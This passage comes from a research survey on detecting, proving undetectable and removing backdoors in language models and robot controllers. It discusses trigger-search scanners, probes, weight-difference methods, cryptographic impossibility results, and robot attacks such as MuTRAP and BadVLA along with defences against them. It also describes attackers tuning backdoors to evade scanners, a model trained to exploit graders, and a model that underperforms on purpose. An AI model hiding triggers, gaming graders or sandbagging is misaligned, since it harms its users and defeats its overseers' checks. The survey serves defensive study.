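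Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could test each token in a vocabulary of 50,000, but there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, and many triggers are longer than two tokens.

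Jailbreaks cause trouble here too. In one model, 97% of the random tokens made it label a harmful request as safe, so the trigger's first place on the list meant nothing. In another, the trigger came 345th. Hughes and colleagues found a way to separate the two. They measured how strongly the wording of a prompt affects the weights involved in refusing a harmful request. For a candidate string c, they calculated

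ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c),

where σ₁ is the strength of that connection. A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes ρ small. Keeping only candidates with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the triggers.

Some triggers are ideas instead of specific strings. One group of models learned to misbehave when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden under any of several names. In one of them, phrases naming Donald Trump or Barack Obama activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time. This leakage helps an auditor, who only has to try something close to the trigger. In other models, the payload was hostility towards one famous person, and the trigger was a conversation about that person. An auditor who didn't already suspect the target wouldn't find this by searching through tokens.

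Hughes and colleagues also found that some backdoors changed a model's score on a standard test of truthfulness by up to 10 percentage points. They suggest using such changes as a warning sign, but they measured them against a clean model with otherwise identical training, which a buyer would rarely have. They conclude that no method they tested reliably reveals every backdoor.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

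Haselhorst and colleagues developed activation-matched fine-tuning, a method that requires no assumptions about the trigger or the payload. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights and a public model believed to be clean. The auditor fine-tunes the public model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations, the numbers each layer produces while processing an input, closely match the suspect model's. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate everything about the suspect model except the backdoor.

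The auditor then gives both models a much wider range of prompts and measures how far apart their activations are. For a prompt x, one version of the score is

s(x) = Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖,

where h is a layer's activations and the sum covers all the layers. A high score means the suspect is doing something that its imitator never learned.

One of the test models answered with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, and the group about Harry Potter ranked first, even though its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that activated the backdoor. An auditor would know from that ranking what to investigate. All eight backdoored models reacted much more strongly to their triggers than to ordinary prompts. The method also picked out a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice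 tests.

The method only ranks groups of prompts, so a person still has to decide whether a high-scoring group is suspicious. Even a clean model has a top-ranked group, and the study gives no false-alarm rate. The researchers also wrote some groups to be close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. But a trigger made of random characters has no related topics, so an ordinary collection might contain nothing close to it. The models tested all had between 7 billion and 9 billion weights. Each audit requires a new round of fine-tuning.

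The researchers also tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to stay close to the clean one. This lowered the model's score but damaged the backdoor, which worked only 13% or 35% of the time at the strongest setting, depending on the version. The result is encouraging, but they tried this on only one backdoor.

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) starts to teach a new, artificial backdoor to both the suspect model and a clean one, then compares their initial errors. A model that already has one backdoor should learn another more easily. The paper also raises a problem for scanning. Some developers give a model a watermark, a secret input that produces a particular reply and proves who owns the model. A watermark works the same way as a backdoor, so a scanner could correctly detect a hidden trigger that gives nobody control.

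### Probes that monitor a running model

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate what kind of processing the model is doing. Researchers build one by collecting activations from two contrasting sets of prompts and finding the direction d that best separates them. For a new input with activations h, the score is the dot product d · h, and a high score raises an alert.

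In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the "Sleeper Agents" models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the probes identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC of over 99%, although the examples used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing would give 50%.

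Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such techniques need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor doesn't have. This limits inspections before sale, because a probe can't detect a backdoor while it is inactive. It matters less for a device in use. If an attacker sends the trigger to a robot, a probe running alongside its model might detect the backdoor activating. The device's maker would have to build the probe in, since an owner normally can't read the model's activations.

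A probe can detect a trigger without identifying the mechanism behind it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless language-switching triggers in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. It broke the models' activations down into simpler features, which separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response. Switching off other features later in the processing could suppress the response. Someone repairing a model would have to find those later features, because blocking the ones that detect the trigger might have no effect.

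### Reading the trigger from the weights alone

Khilar developed a method that, unlike the ones above, doesn't require running the suspect model. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the original model it was fine-tuned from, and about five clean models fine-tuned from the same original.

The method starts by subtracting the weights of a clean reference model from the suspect's, which gives the difference ΔW. If the fine-tuning taught the suspect to watch for a particular token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates

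σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖,

where x(k) is the set of numbers that represents the token when it reaches a given layer. This raw score is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its usual range in clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

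where μ(k) is the average for clean models and s(k) is the standard deviation. The token with the highest z is the suspected piece of the trigger.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then tested it on new triggers. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 was part of the real trigger. Someone with that token can try likely completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes. Earlier weight-based detectors could only indicate whether a model seemed poisoned, and one required 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for training.

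The method fails against attackers who design their backdoors to evade it. It found none of 16 backdoors when the attacker had kept them out of the layers it reads, and neither of two when the attacker had trained the models to score low on its formula. In the second case, the backdoors still worked every time and the models were as accurate as before. Khilar found that the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the layers examined, so a version that reported several candidates might catch it. That version would probably raise more false alarms, but nobody has measured how many.

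It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models, since none of those tested had more than about half a billion weights. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion weights to 65% on models with 7 billion. The subtraction also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original model, because the clean models fine-tuned from it would have the same backdoor. A robot maker that builds on somebody else's model would need another method to check that model.

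### Audits of models with planted goals

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether teams of people, rather than a single scanner, could find a model's hidden goal. They trained the model to pursue the goal of exploiting flaws in the automated graders that developers use in training. Four teams who didn't know the goal then tried to discover it. The three with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

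This is good evidence that skilled people with enough access can find something they were not told to look for. But the goal influenced the model's behaviour in many situations, so the teams did not have to find a trigger first. Haselhorst and colleagues call this kind of audit feasible but laborious.

Finding a trigger is difficult even when the auditor already knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this case by looking for internal changes that made a model produce the bad action, then trying to interpret those changes as a description of the trigger. The method worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

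Asking a model whether it has been altered is sometimes useful. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which some altered models, when questioned in the right way, gave answers stating that somebody had modified them. A denial would be poor evidence that a model is unaltered, since an attacker could train it to give one.

### What a clean scan is worth

The probability that a model has a backdoor, given a scan result, depends on the scanner's detection rate, its false-alarm rate and how common backdoored models are. Nobody has a good estimate of how common they are, so any calculation has to assume a rate.

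Suppose one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a scanner detects 88% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. For a million models, the results would be:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 880 | 9,990 | 10,870 |
| Cleared | 120 | 989,010 | 989,130 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 880 of the 10,870 flagged models, about 8%, are poisoned. If a model is cleared, the buyer's risk of a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000.

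The 1% false-alarm rate is a guess. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate as high as about 21% with 95% confidence (solving (1 − p)^13 = 0.05 for p). At 21%, only about 0.4% of flagged models would be poisoned. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms. For at least half of the alarms to be correct, the rate would have to be below about 0.09%, and showing that would take about 3,400 clean models with no false alarms.

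False alarms are less of a problem if the scanner outputs a suspected trigger, because the auditor can test it on the model. Even 10,000 alarms would be manageable if a computer could test each suspected trigger and dismiss most of them. The *ToxScreen* results suggest that some would be hard to dismiss, since a string that makes a model misbehave may be an ordinary jailbreak rather than a hidden trigger.

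A second scanner could also help. If it had the same two rates and its errors were independent of the first scanner's, about 89% of the models that both flagged would be poisoned, and only about one in 68,000 of the models that both cleared would have a backdoor. But scanners often fail on the same models. Two that depend on the model repeating its training data would probably miss the same sparsely poisoned models, so the second clean result would add very little evidence.

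The detection rate is the most doubtful number in the calculation because researchers measured it on backdoors that nobody had designed to escape the scanner. Attackers can run a published scanner on their own model before releasing it. Cryptographers have also constructed backdoors that, under certain assumptions, no practical inspection can find. If a scanner detects none of the models from attackers who prepare in these ways, a clean result does not reduce the risk from them.

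## Is there a proof that some model backdoors cannot be found?

There are such proofs, but they depend on widely held assumptions in cryptography. When an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its answers, the proof covers any training method. When the auditor also has the weights, the existing proofs cover only special kinds of network or rely on techniques that are far too slow to use. The proofs show that no inspection method can work on every model, but they don't show that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable.

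### The two theorems of 2022

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which it can use to make the model approve any application by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

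Their definition of "undetectable" compares a model h from honest training with a backdoored model h′. Suppose an auditor has a test A that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a practical amount of time, the difference

|P(A(h′) = 1) − P(A(h) = 1)|

is negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power of 1/n as the security parameter n, which is roughly the length of the key, increases. The first probability is the test's detection rate and the second is its false-alarm rate. A scanner that flagged 88% of such backdoored models would therefore also flag almost exactly 88% of clean ones, and its results would be worthless.

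The first theorem concerns auditors who can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every training procedure has a backdoored version whose models these auditors cannot distinguish from honestly trained ones. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but impractical to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

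Digital signatures help explain why this is possible. A robot that accepts only signed updates rejects every update from people without the private key, however many they send. A backdoor trigger can work like a valid signature, which the model can recognise but only the key's owner can produce.

The first theorem does not cover an auditor who has the weights, because that auditor might notice that such a model contains something unusual. Trigger reconstruction would still fail, because even with the weights, no practical method can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. Recordings of past attacks would not help anyone make new triggers either.

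The second theorem covers auditors who have the weights and even the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and only the last layer learns from the data. The dishonest trainer uses the correct method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are too hard even for quantum computers. Much post-quantum encryption relies on the same assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

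They concluded that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible." This claim is broader than what they proved about auditors who have the model's weights. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, the second theorem requires weights drawn from a known random distribution. Ordinary training changes all the layers of a large model, so its weights no longer follow a known distribution.

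### Later results that extend or narrow the theorems

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) reported in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key to the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 can efficiently find inputs that fool the model, and can do so better than the key's owner. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage over strangers, so an auditor's failure to find it would matter little.

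Their own backdoor does give its owner an advantage that nobody else can match in practice, and it works in networks with many layers. It is also harder to detect, because even unlimited computing power would barely help. Suppose the first layer compresses n input numbers into m. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, the best test has a detection rate only about √(m/n) higher than its false-alarm rate. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the difference is about 10 percentage points, so a test that flags 5% of clean models would catch only about 15% of backdoored ones.

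This result also requires the first layer to be random and stay fixed during training, the later layers not to stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs to be whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital picture. The backdoor lets its owner do less than the one in the bank example. For any input, the owner can find a different input that the model treats as almost identical, but cannot choose the model's answer.

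In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues extended the earlier work to language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour a scrambled copy came from. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this as far from practical, and note that even the models without backdoors in the proof must contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary language models don't. They also mention new constructions for pre-trained image classifiers. These constructions are closer to the models in real products, but their guarantees of undetectability are weaker.

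*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes backdoors planted through training data from cryptographic ones, which an attacker plants by editing the model directly or tampering with its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues had already suspected that poisoned data would leave traces that an auditor with the weights could find. The theorems therefore don't cover a backdoor that an outsider plants by putting a few hundred documents on the internet, but they might cover one planted by a dishonest developer. This is only moderately reassuring, because a backdoor without a proof of undetectability can still escape every existing scanner.

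There is also a limit that doesn't depend on cryptography. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues treated detection as a statistical test and proved that no detector can work without assumptions about the attacker, except when the data can take only a very small number of values. They added that detection can still succeed in specific situations, as published scanners have shown.

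### Catching a backdoor when somebody uses it

A defender who can't find a backdoor in advance might still recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this possibility as a game. It concerns a class of functions that answer yes or no, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and has four steps:

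1. The attacker chooses an original function f from the class and a probability distribution for the inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x*, but may disagree with f on no more than a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which it is.

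The defender can read the function's full description. A class of functions is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

The random trigger gives the defender a large advantage. An attacker who could choose the trigger could make the original and backdoored functions symmetric, so the defender would have no way to tell which was which. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so a defense that wins this game isn't guaranteed to work against them.

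With unlimited computing time, the best achievable confidence depends on the class's VC dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can give every possible combination of yes and no answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. The best confidence is 1 − Θ(dε), where Θ hides a constant factor, or one half, whichever is higher. The defender can reach it by learning many replacement functions from random samples of the suspect function's answers, then taking a vote of their outputs on the suspicious input.

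Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. In the proof, each replacement learns from about 200,000 samples. The chance that the attacker changed the answer to any of those samples is at most about 20%, so most replacements learn only from unaltered answers. With enough votes, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game, because a function that differs from the original on almost no inputs must be unusual in its class.

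This strategy can take exponential time, which makes it impractical for large problems. Christiano and colleagues showed that a fast defence exists for any class that can be learned quickly from examples.

Decision trees have an even faster defence when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. A random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a particular leaf 20 tests deep. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change its answer for at most one input in a trillion, or about 2⁻⁴⁰. The original and backdoored trees must apply at least 40 tests between them to the trigger, since otherwise they would disagree on too many inputs. The original tree applies 20 or more tests to fewer than 0.1% of random inputs, so the backdoored tree must apply more than 20 to over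 99.9% of triggers. Flagging any input that needs 20 or more tests would therefore catch these triggers and raise false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of normal inputs.

The defender here looks at how the function computed its answer, as researchers do when they probe a running language model. Christiano and colleagues hope similar methods will work for more complicated functions, but they had few examples.

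Christiano and colleagues prove their main negative result for Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that can carry out any ordinary computation. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no fast defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. The defender does hardly better than guessing, even with the complete circuit and the trigger. Neural networks can imitate these circuits, so no fast defence can work for every possible neural network either. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the scrambled circuits in their proof, although a trained network may be hard to understand in a less formal sense.

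### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The main reply to these theorems is that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest method applies when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs, so that it changes at a nearly steady rate along any straight line. To get an answer for an input that an attacker may have prepared, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it. The defender runs the model on those two, never on the suspect input itself, and extends the line through the two answers to estimate the third. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median of the estimates.

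This works because each random input, taken alone, is typical, and the attacker can't have corrupted many typical inputs without making the model noticeably inaccurate. The number of questions does not grow with the number of input values, and the defender needs no new training data.

Cleaning a model's answers can make them less accurate. With n input values, the basic method guarantees an answer only to within 20n times the model's usual error. For example, if a model takes 100 input values and is normally accurate to within 0.001, its cleaned answers are guaranteed to be accurate only to within 2.

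Goldwasser and colleagues also developed methods for polynomial relationships and for a class that includes small decision trees. They call a method secure if its output is essentially what a clean model chosen by the defender would have produced, whatever model the attacker supplied. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a random sample. The proofs also require that inputs be evenly distributed and that correct answers follow one of these simple patterns, which the attacker cannot influence.

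A household robot meets few of these conditions. Pictures of a kitchen are not evenly distributed random pixels, and nobody has shown that the correct arm movement is a nearly linear function of them. The same paper shows that when the relationship between inputs and outputs has no useful structure, cleaning a model can require about as much data as training a new one. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real models.

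Two simpler ways of removing backdoors can also fail. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. This defence can neutralise a trigger that makes only small changes to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it. They also proved that a dishonest trainer can build any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves its weights unchanged. An owner therefore can't assume that a little fine-tuning will remove a backdoor, though a network that never responds to fine-tuning would look suspicious.

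### What this means for a real device

If the company that trained a robot's model is untrustworthy, no inspection of the finished model can rule out every possible backdoor. Better scanners won't change this unless the cryptographic assumptions behind the proof turn out to be false.

The theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist but do not show how often they occur. In laboratory tests, scanners have found many less carefully designed backdoors. Most of the proofs also describe what happens as keys and models grow without limit, so applying them to a particular model would require specific key lengths and an estimate of the computing power needed to break those keys.

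An auditor who watched the training has a better chance of finding a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with the original secret key from their circuit construction could easily detect the trigger. But watching the data and the calculations may not be enough, because the trainer in the second 2022 theorem tampered only with the random numbers. The NSA's elliptic curves raised a similar suspicion because the origin of their starting numbers was not public, although the formula was.

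Goldwasser and colleagues suggested three remedies in 2022. The customer could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove they were chosen fairly, or several independent servers could generate them together, provided at least one was honest. The trainer would also have to prove that the rest of the training followed the agreed procedure, and producing that proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. This approach suits a customer who has already decided how to train the model and only needs somebody else's computers. It is much harder to apply when the supplier also chooses the data and the method, as is usual when a robot maker buys a finished model.

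## What changes when an AI model moves a robot?

An AI model that moves a robot can have a backdoor that makes the robot perform a physical action when triggered by an object, a scene or the robot's own recent movements. Researchers have planted such backdoors in simulated robots and a few real ones, and most of the backdoors worked nearly every time. The best defences also worked well in simulation, but tests on physical robots have been small.

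### Planners and vision-language-action models

In one common design, a language model plans the robot's actions. If the owner asks for coffee, the model writes steps such as "find the cup" and "pick up the cup", and other software turns each step into movements. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) explains that a robot needs to check whether a plan is feasible before starting, and may have to change it when an object moves or an action fails. These checks are meant to catch plans that won't work, so they can miss a harmful plan that is feasible.

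A vision-language-action model does without the written plan. It takes a camera picture and an instruction and outputs the next small movement. For the robot arm in *BadVLA* (2025), each movement consists of seven numbers:

a = (Δx, Δy, Δz, Δα, Δβ, Δγ, g).

The first three numbers set how far the hand moves in each direction, the next three set how far it turns, and g controls the gripper. The model then receives a new picture and repeats the process, often for hundreds of steps. An auditor can read a planner's list and notice a knife in it, but can tell almost nothing from seven numbers about what the robot will do.

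### Triggers that are not words

A trigger for a text-only chatbot has to be text, but a robot's model may also receive pictures, joint positions and a record of its recent actions, and a trigger can be in any of them. *FlowHijack* (2026) argues that objects suit an attacker better than words, because vision-language-action models respond more strongly to what they see and because it's hard to add words to someone else's command unnoticed. Its triggers include the state of an ordinary object, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer, and conditions that depend on the meaning of the whole scene.

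Some triggers depend on the robot's own physical state rather than its surroundings. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses a robot arm's starting position, and *StepTrigger* (2026) uses a legged robot's contact with the ground. Monitoring network traffic would not reveal such a trigger, just as it would not have revealed the locks in the Newag trains.

### What researchers have demonstrated

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University planted backdoors in planners for household robots built on seven language models (*MuTRAP*, 2025). The planners produced the complete harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time when an instruction contained a trigger word, and avoided harmful actions at least 99.4% of the time when it didn't. The backdoor was in a small set of extra numbers that adapts a shared language model to one robot's job, so an auditor who scanned only the shared model would miss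 it.

The backdoor had little visible effect on normal work. The researchers used five of the models to plan six household tasks and ran the plans in a simulator. The clean planners' average success rates ranged from 37% to 69%, and the backdoored version of each did slightly better. On single tasks, the backdoored planners sometimes did much better and sometimes much worse, so a buyer could not have used those results as a warning sign.

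In planners with many triggers, unrelated words occasionally set off the backdoor. With ten triggers, an unrelated word in the trigger's position produced a harmful plan up to 2.5% of the time. If each word has an independent 2.5% chance, an auditor who tried about 120 random words would have a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once.

The team also ran a harmful plan on a real robot arm, with a toy knife and a toy hand. The project's web page, *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, has videos of one harmful run and one normal run. The test shows that a real robot can carry out such a plan, but the researchers gave no success rate for the physical robot.

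In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) tested a trigger made of the robot's own past actions. At Michigan Technological University, they simulated three Unitree robot dogs that a language model had to guide out of a room. The model was supposed to stop the robot after a particular sequence of three moves. It did so in 269 of 270 trials, and in the remaining one the robot left the room before the researchers could start the attack.

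Several details make the result less alarming. The researchers wrote the sequence into the robot's recorded history by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would arise naturally or how an attacker would bring it about. The payload they tested made the robot stop, not collide with anything. The backdoor was a sentence in the controller's written instructions, not something the model had learned in training. Anyone allowed to read those instructions could have found it, although a customer who rents the controller as an online service usually can't read them.

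Without the trigger, the robots escaped in 240 of 270 trials (89%). Obidov and colleagues conclude that the backdoor did not interfere with normal work, but they report no trials with a clean controller for comparison.

*BadVLA* tested backdoors in vision-language-action models, entirely in simulation. The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. With the trigger in view, the main model's success at its tasks fell from over 90% to between 0% and 5%. Without it, success was at most five percentage points below that of a clean model. The paper reports average attack success rates of 96% to 98%, depending on the trigger, but a successful attack here means that the robot failed at its task, not that it obeyed the attacker. The backdoor remained after the researchers retrained the model for other tasks.

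*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later used the same attack on a real robot arm with a newer model. The trigger cut the model's success to 1 in 30 runs on each of two tasks. The backdoor was more noticeable this time. On a task that involved putting strawberries in a bowl, the backdoored model succeeded in only 17 of 30 runs without the trigger, compared with 26 of 30 for a clean model. A buyer with no clean model for comparison would probably have thought the robot was just bad at the task.

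Other backdoors give the attacker more control. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes one that makes a robot carry out a long sequence of movements chosen in advance. In *TrojanRobot* (2024), Wang, Pan and colleagues attacked a real robot arm through the part of its software that recognises objects. When told to move a board to a person, the robot tried to move the person to the board. Most of the robot backdoor studies listed in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) used simulators rather than physical robots.

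### Why robots are harder to test than chatbots

An auditor cannot test a robot in every possible scene. If a kitchen contains 50 objects and each can be in any of 20 places, there are 20^50, or about 10^65, possible arrangements. An auditor who assumes that a backdoor's trigger is a single object in a single place has only 1,000 cases to try, which would take about 17 hours at a minute each. If the trigger is a pair of objects, there are 490,000 cases, which would take about 340 days. Both time estimates assume that the auditor has thought of the right objects.

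A trigger made of past actions may be easier to search for, because the auditor can feed the controller invented histories without moving the robot. With six possible actions, there are only 216 sequences of three actions but about 60 million sequences of ten.

Simulators can run thousands of trials cheaply, but the results don't exactly match those on a physical robot. The backdoored model that Fu and colleagues put on the real arm completed between 80% and 96% of its simulated tasks without the trigger, and succeeded 57% and 93% of the time on the two physical tasks. Lighting, camera noise and friction could also change whether a trigger works, so a robot that behaves normally in simulation might still react to the real trigger object.

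Harm may also come from a series of steps that are each normal. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with unrelated chores in between. With a vision-language-action model, the steps are even smaller. In *BadVLA*, the triggered arm started normally and gradually drifted off course, with no sudden movement for a monitor to detect.

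### Checking a plan before the robot acts

The Binghamton group developed PROTEA as a defence against harmful plans, whatever caused them. It uses a second language model as a judge. The system first removes objects unrelated to the plan from the description of the room. The judge then receives one step at a time, with the current state of the room and the previous steps, and decides whether the step is malicious. If the judge decides it is not, another call to a language model works out how the step would change the room, and the judge moves on to the next one. If the judge labels a step malicious, the robot stops. In the bleach example, the system should still have a record of what is in the cup when the robot reaches for it.

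To test this, the researchers started with 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviour into some of them, sometimes spreading it out among normal steps. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. These were the results for the three judges that did best with the simpler method:

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Correct alarms, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Correct alarms, PROTEA |
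|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

With these judges, PROTEA caught about as many harmful plans as the simpler method but raised more false alarms. Checking one step at a time led the judges to flag harmless actions, such as a robot approaching a rubbish bin or throwing away clean towels. PROTEA was more useful with three weaker judges, which had missed 21% to 49% of harmful plans when given the whole plan at once. All the judges are old by late 2026 standards, and current models would probably do better.

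Altaweel and colleagues report what share of alarms were correct, but not what share of harmless plans set off an alarm. If half of the test plans had been harmful, the table would imply that PROTEA stopped 22% to 43% of harmless plans, and the simpler method 3% to 10%. A robot that made 20 harmless plans a day would then stop needlessly four to nine times a day with PROTEA, and between about five times a week and twice a day with the simpler method. Most owners would soon switch off a safety check that interrupted them nine times a day.

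The judge must also be trustworthy, and the description of the room must be accurate. If a backdoor in the vision software swaps two objects, as in *TrojanRobot*, the judge could approve a harmful plan that looks safe. The researchers inserted the harmful steps themselves, so the detection rates may not apply to plans from a backdoored planner.

Fixed rules are an alternative to using a language model as a judge. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which applies general safety rules to the robot's surroundings and then removes unsafe parts of the robot's plan. Rules are more predictable than a language model's opinion, but somebody has to write them, and Altaweel and colleagues object that the rules often don't work in new settings.

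### Limits on force, speed and area

A robot can also have limits that apply to every movement, whatever the model wants. A controller separate from the model can cap the motors' force and speed and keep the robot inside a permitted area. One way to enforce a boundary is to require

v ≤ k · d,

where v is the robot's speed towards the boundary, d is the remaining distance and k is a constant. If k is 2 per second, a hand half a metre from the boundary may approach it at up to one metre per second, and a hand five centimetres away at only ten centimetres per second. An ideal controller that always obeys this rule never lets the hand cross the line.

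Such limits do not depend on detecting a trigger, so they work equally well against a backdoor, a programming error and an honest mistake. They fail in the example of the bleach in the coffee cup, because every movement there is slow, gentle and inside the kitchen. A plan checker could detect the bleach, but not an arm that swings too fast while carrying out an approved step. A careful maker would use both and would prevent the main software from changing the limits, because an intruder could otherwise turn them off, as Laflamme warned could happen with the Unitree G1's collision detection.

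### Watching the model while it works

A vision-language-action model doesn't produce a written plan that can be checked, so several defences published in 2026 monitor the model or its camera images instead. TrustVLA, by Fu and colleagues, first records the model's internal activity during normal runs. It uses these records to score each new image by how the model's uncertainty is spread across the image and across the model's layers, and to set a threshold for the score.

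When the score R exceeds the threshold τ, the system looks for a patch, at most about 6% of the picture, that brings the score back to normal when covered. If it finds one, it fills in the patch to match its surroundings and lets the robot continue. Otherwise, it enters a fail-safe mode.

In simulation, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 runs with a *BadVLA* trigger (99.5%) and all 2,000 with a trigger from a second attack. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 normal runs of each kind, which by the rule of three puts the false-alarm rate below about 0.15% per run under those conditions. With TrustVLA on, the robot completed 84% to 98% of its tasks despite the trigger. Two much simpler defences, compressing the pictures and adding noise to them, had no effect on either backdoor.

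On the real arm, TrustVLA raised success with the trigger present from 1 in 30 to 15 in 30 on one task and 24 in 30 on the other. That is close to the 17 and 28 that the backdoored model achieved without a trigger. Fu and colleagues claim protection only against small visual triggers, not against triggers that depend on a scene's meaning or aren't visual, or against attackers who design a backdoor to evade the method. Like a probe for a language model, TrustVLA needs access to the model's internal activity.

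*TMT* (October 2026) describes a monitor meant to detect triggers while the robot is working, even on tasks the monitor has not seen. In its demonstration on a real robot, the trigger was an ordinary object, an eggplant, and the instruction to put a carrot in a pot stayed the same.

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a defence that looks for suspicious objects only outside the robot's working area and removes them from the image before it reaches the model. This avoids erasing something the robot needs, but it would miss a trigger among the objects the robot is handling.

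None of these picture-based methods is designed for a trigger in the robot's own history. Obidov and colleagues suggest defending against such triggers by monitoring the robot for unlikely sequences of actions, or by regularly clearing its memory of past actions so that a long trigger cannot build up. Clearing the memory could make the robot worse at long tasks, and they have not yet tested either idea. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) actively searches for triggers in robots and other systems that learn by trial and error. It treats the search as a planning problem and systematically explores possible sequences, without retraining the model.

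### Robots on sale

Nobody has publicly reported finding a trained-in backdoor in a robot on sale. Researchers planted the backdoors in these experiments themselves. Patel (2026) points out in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* that the Binghamton trigger would not make an ordinary robot dangerous.

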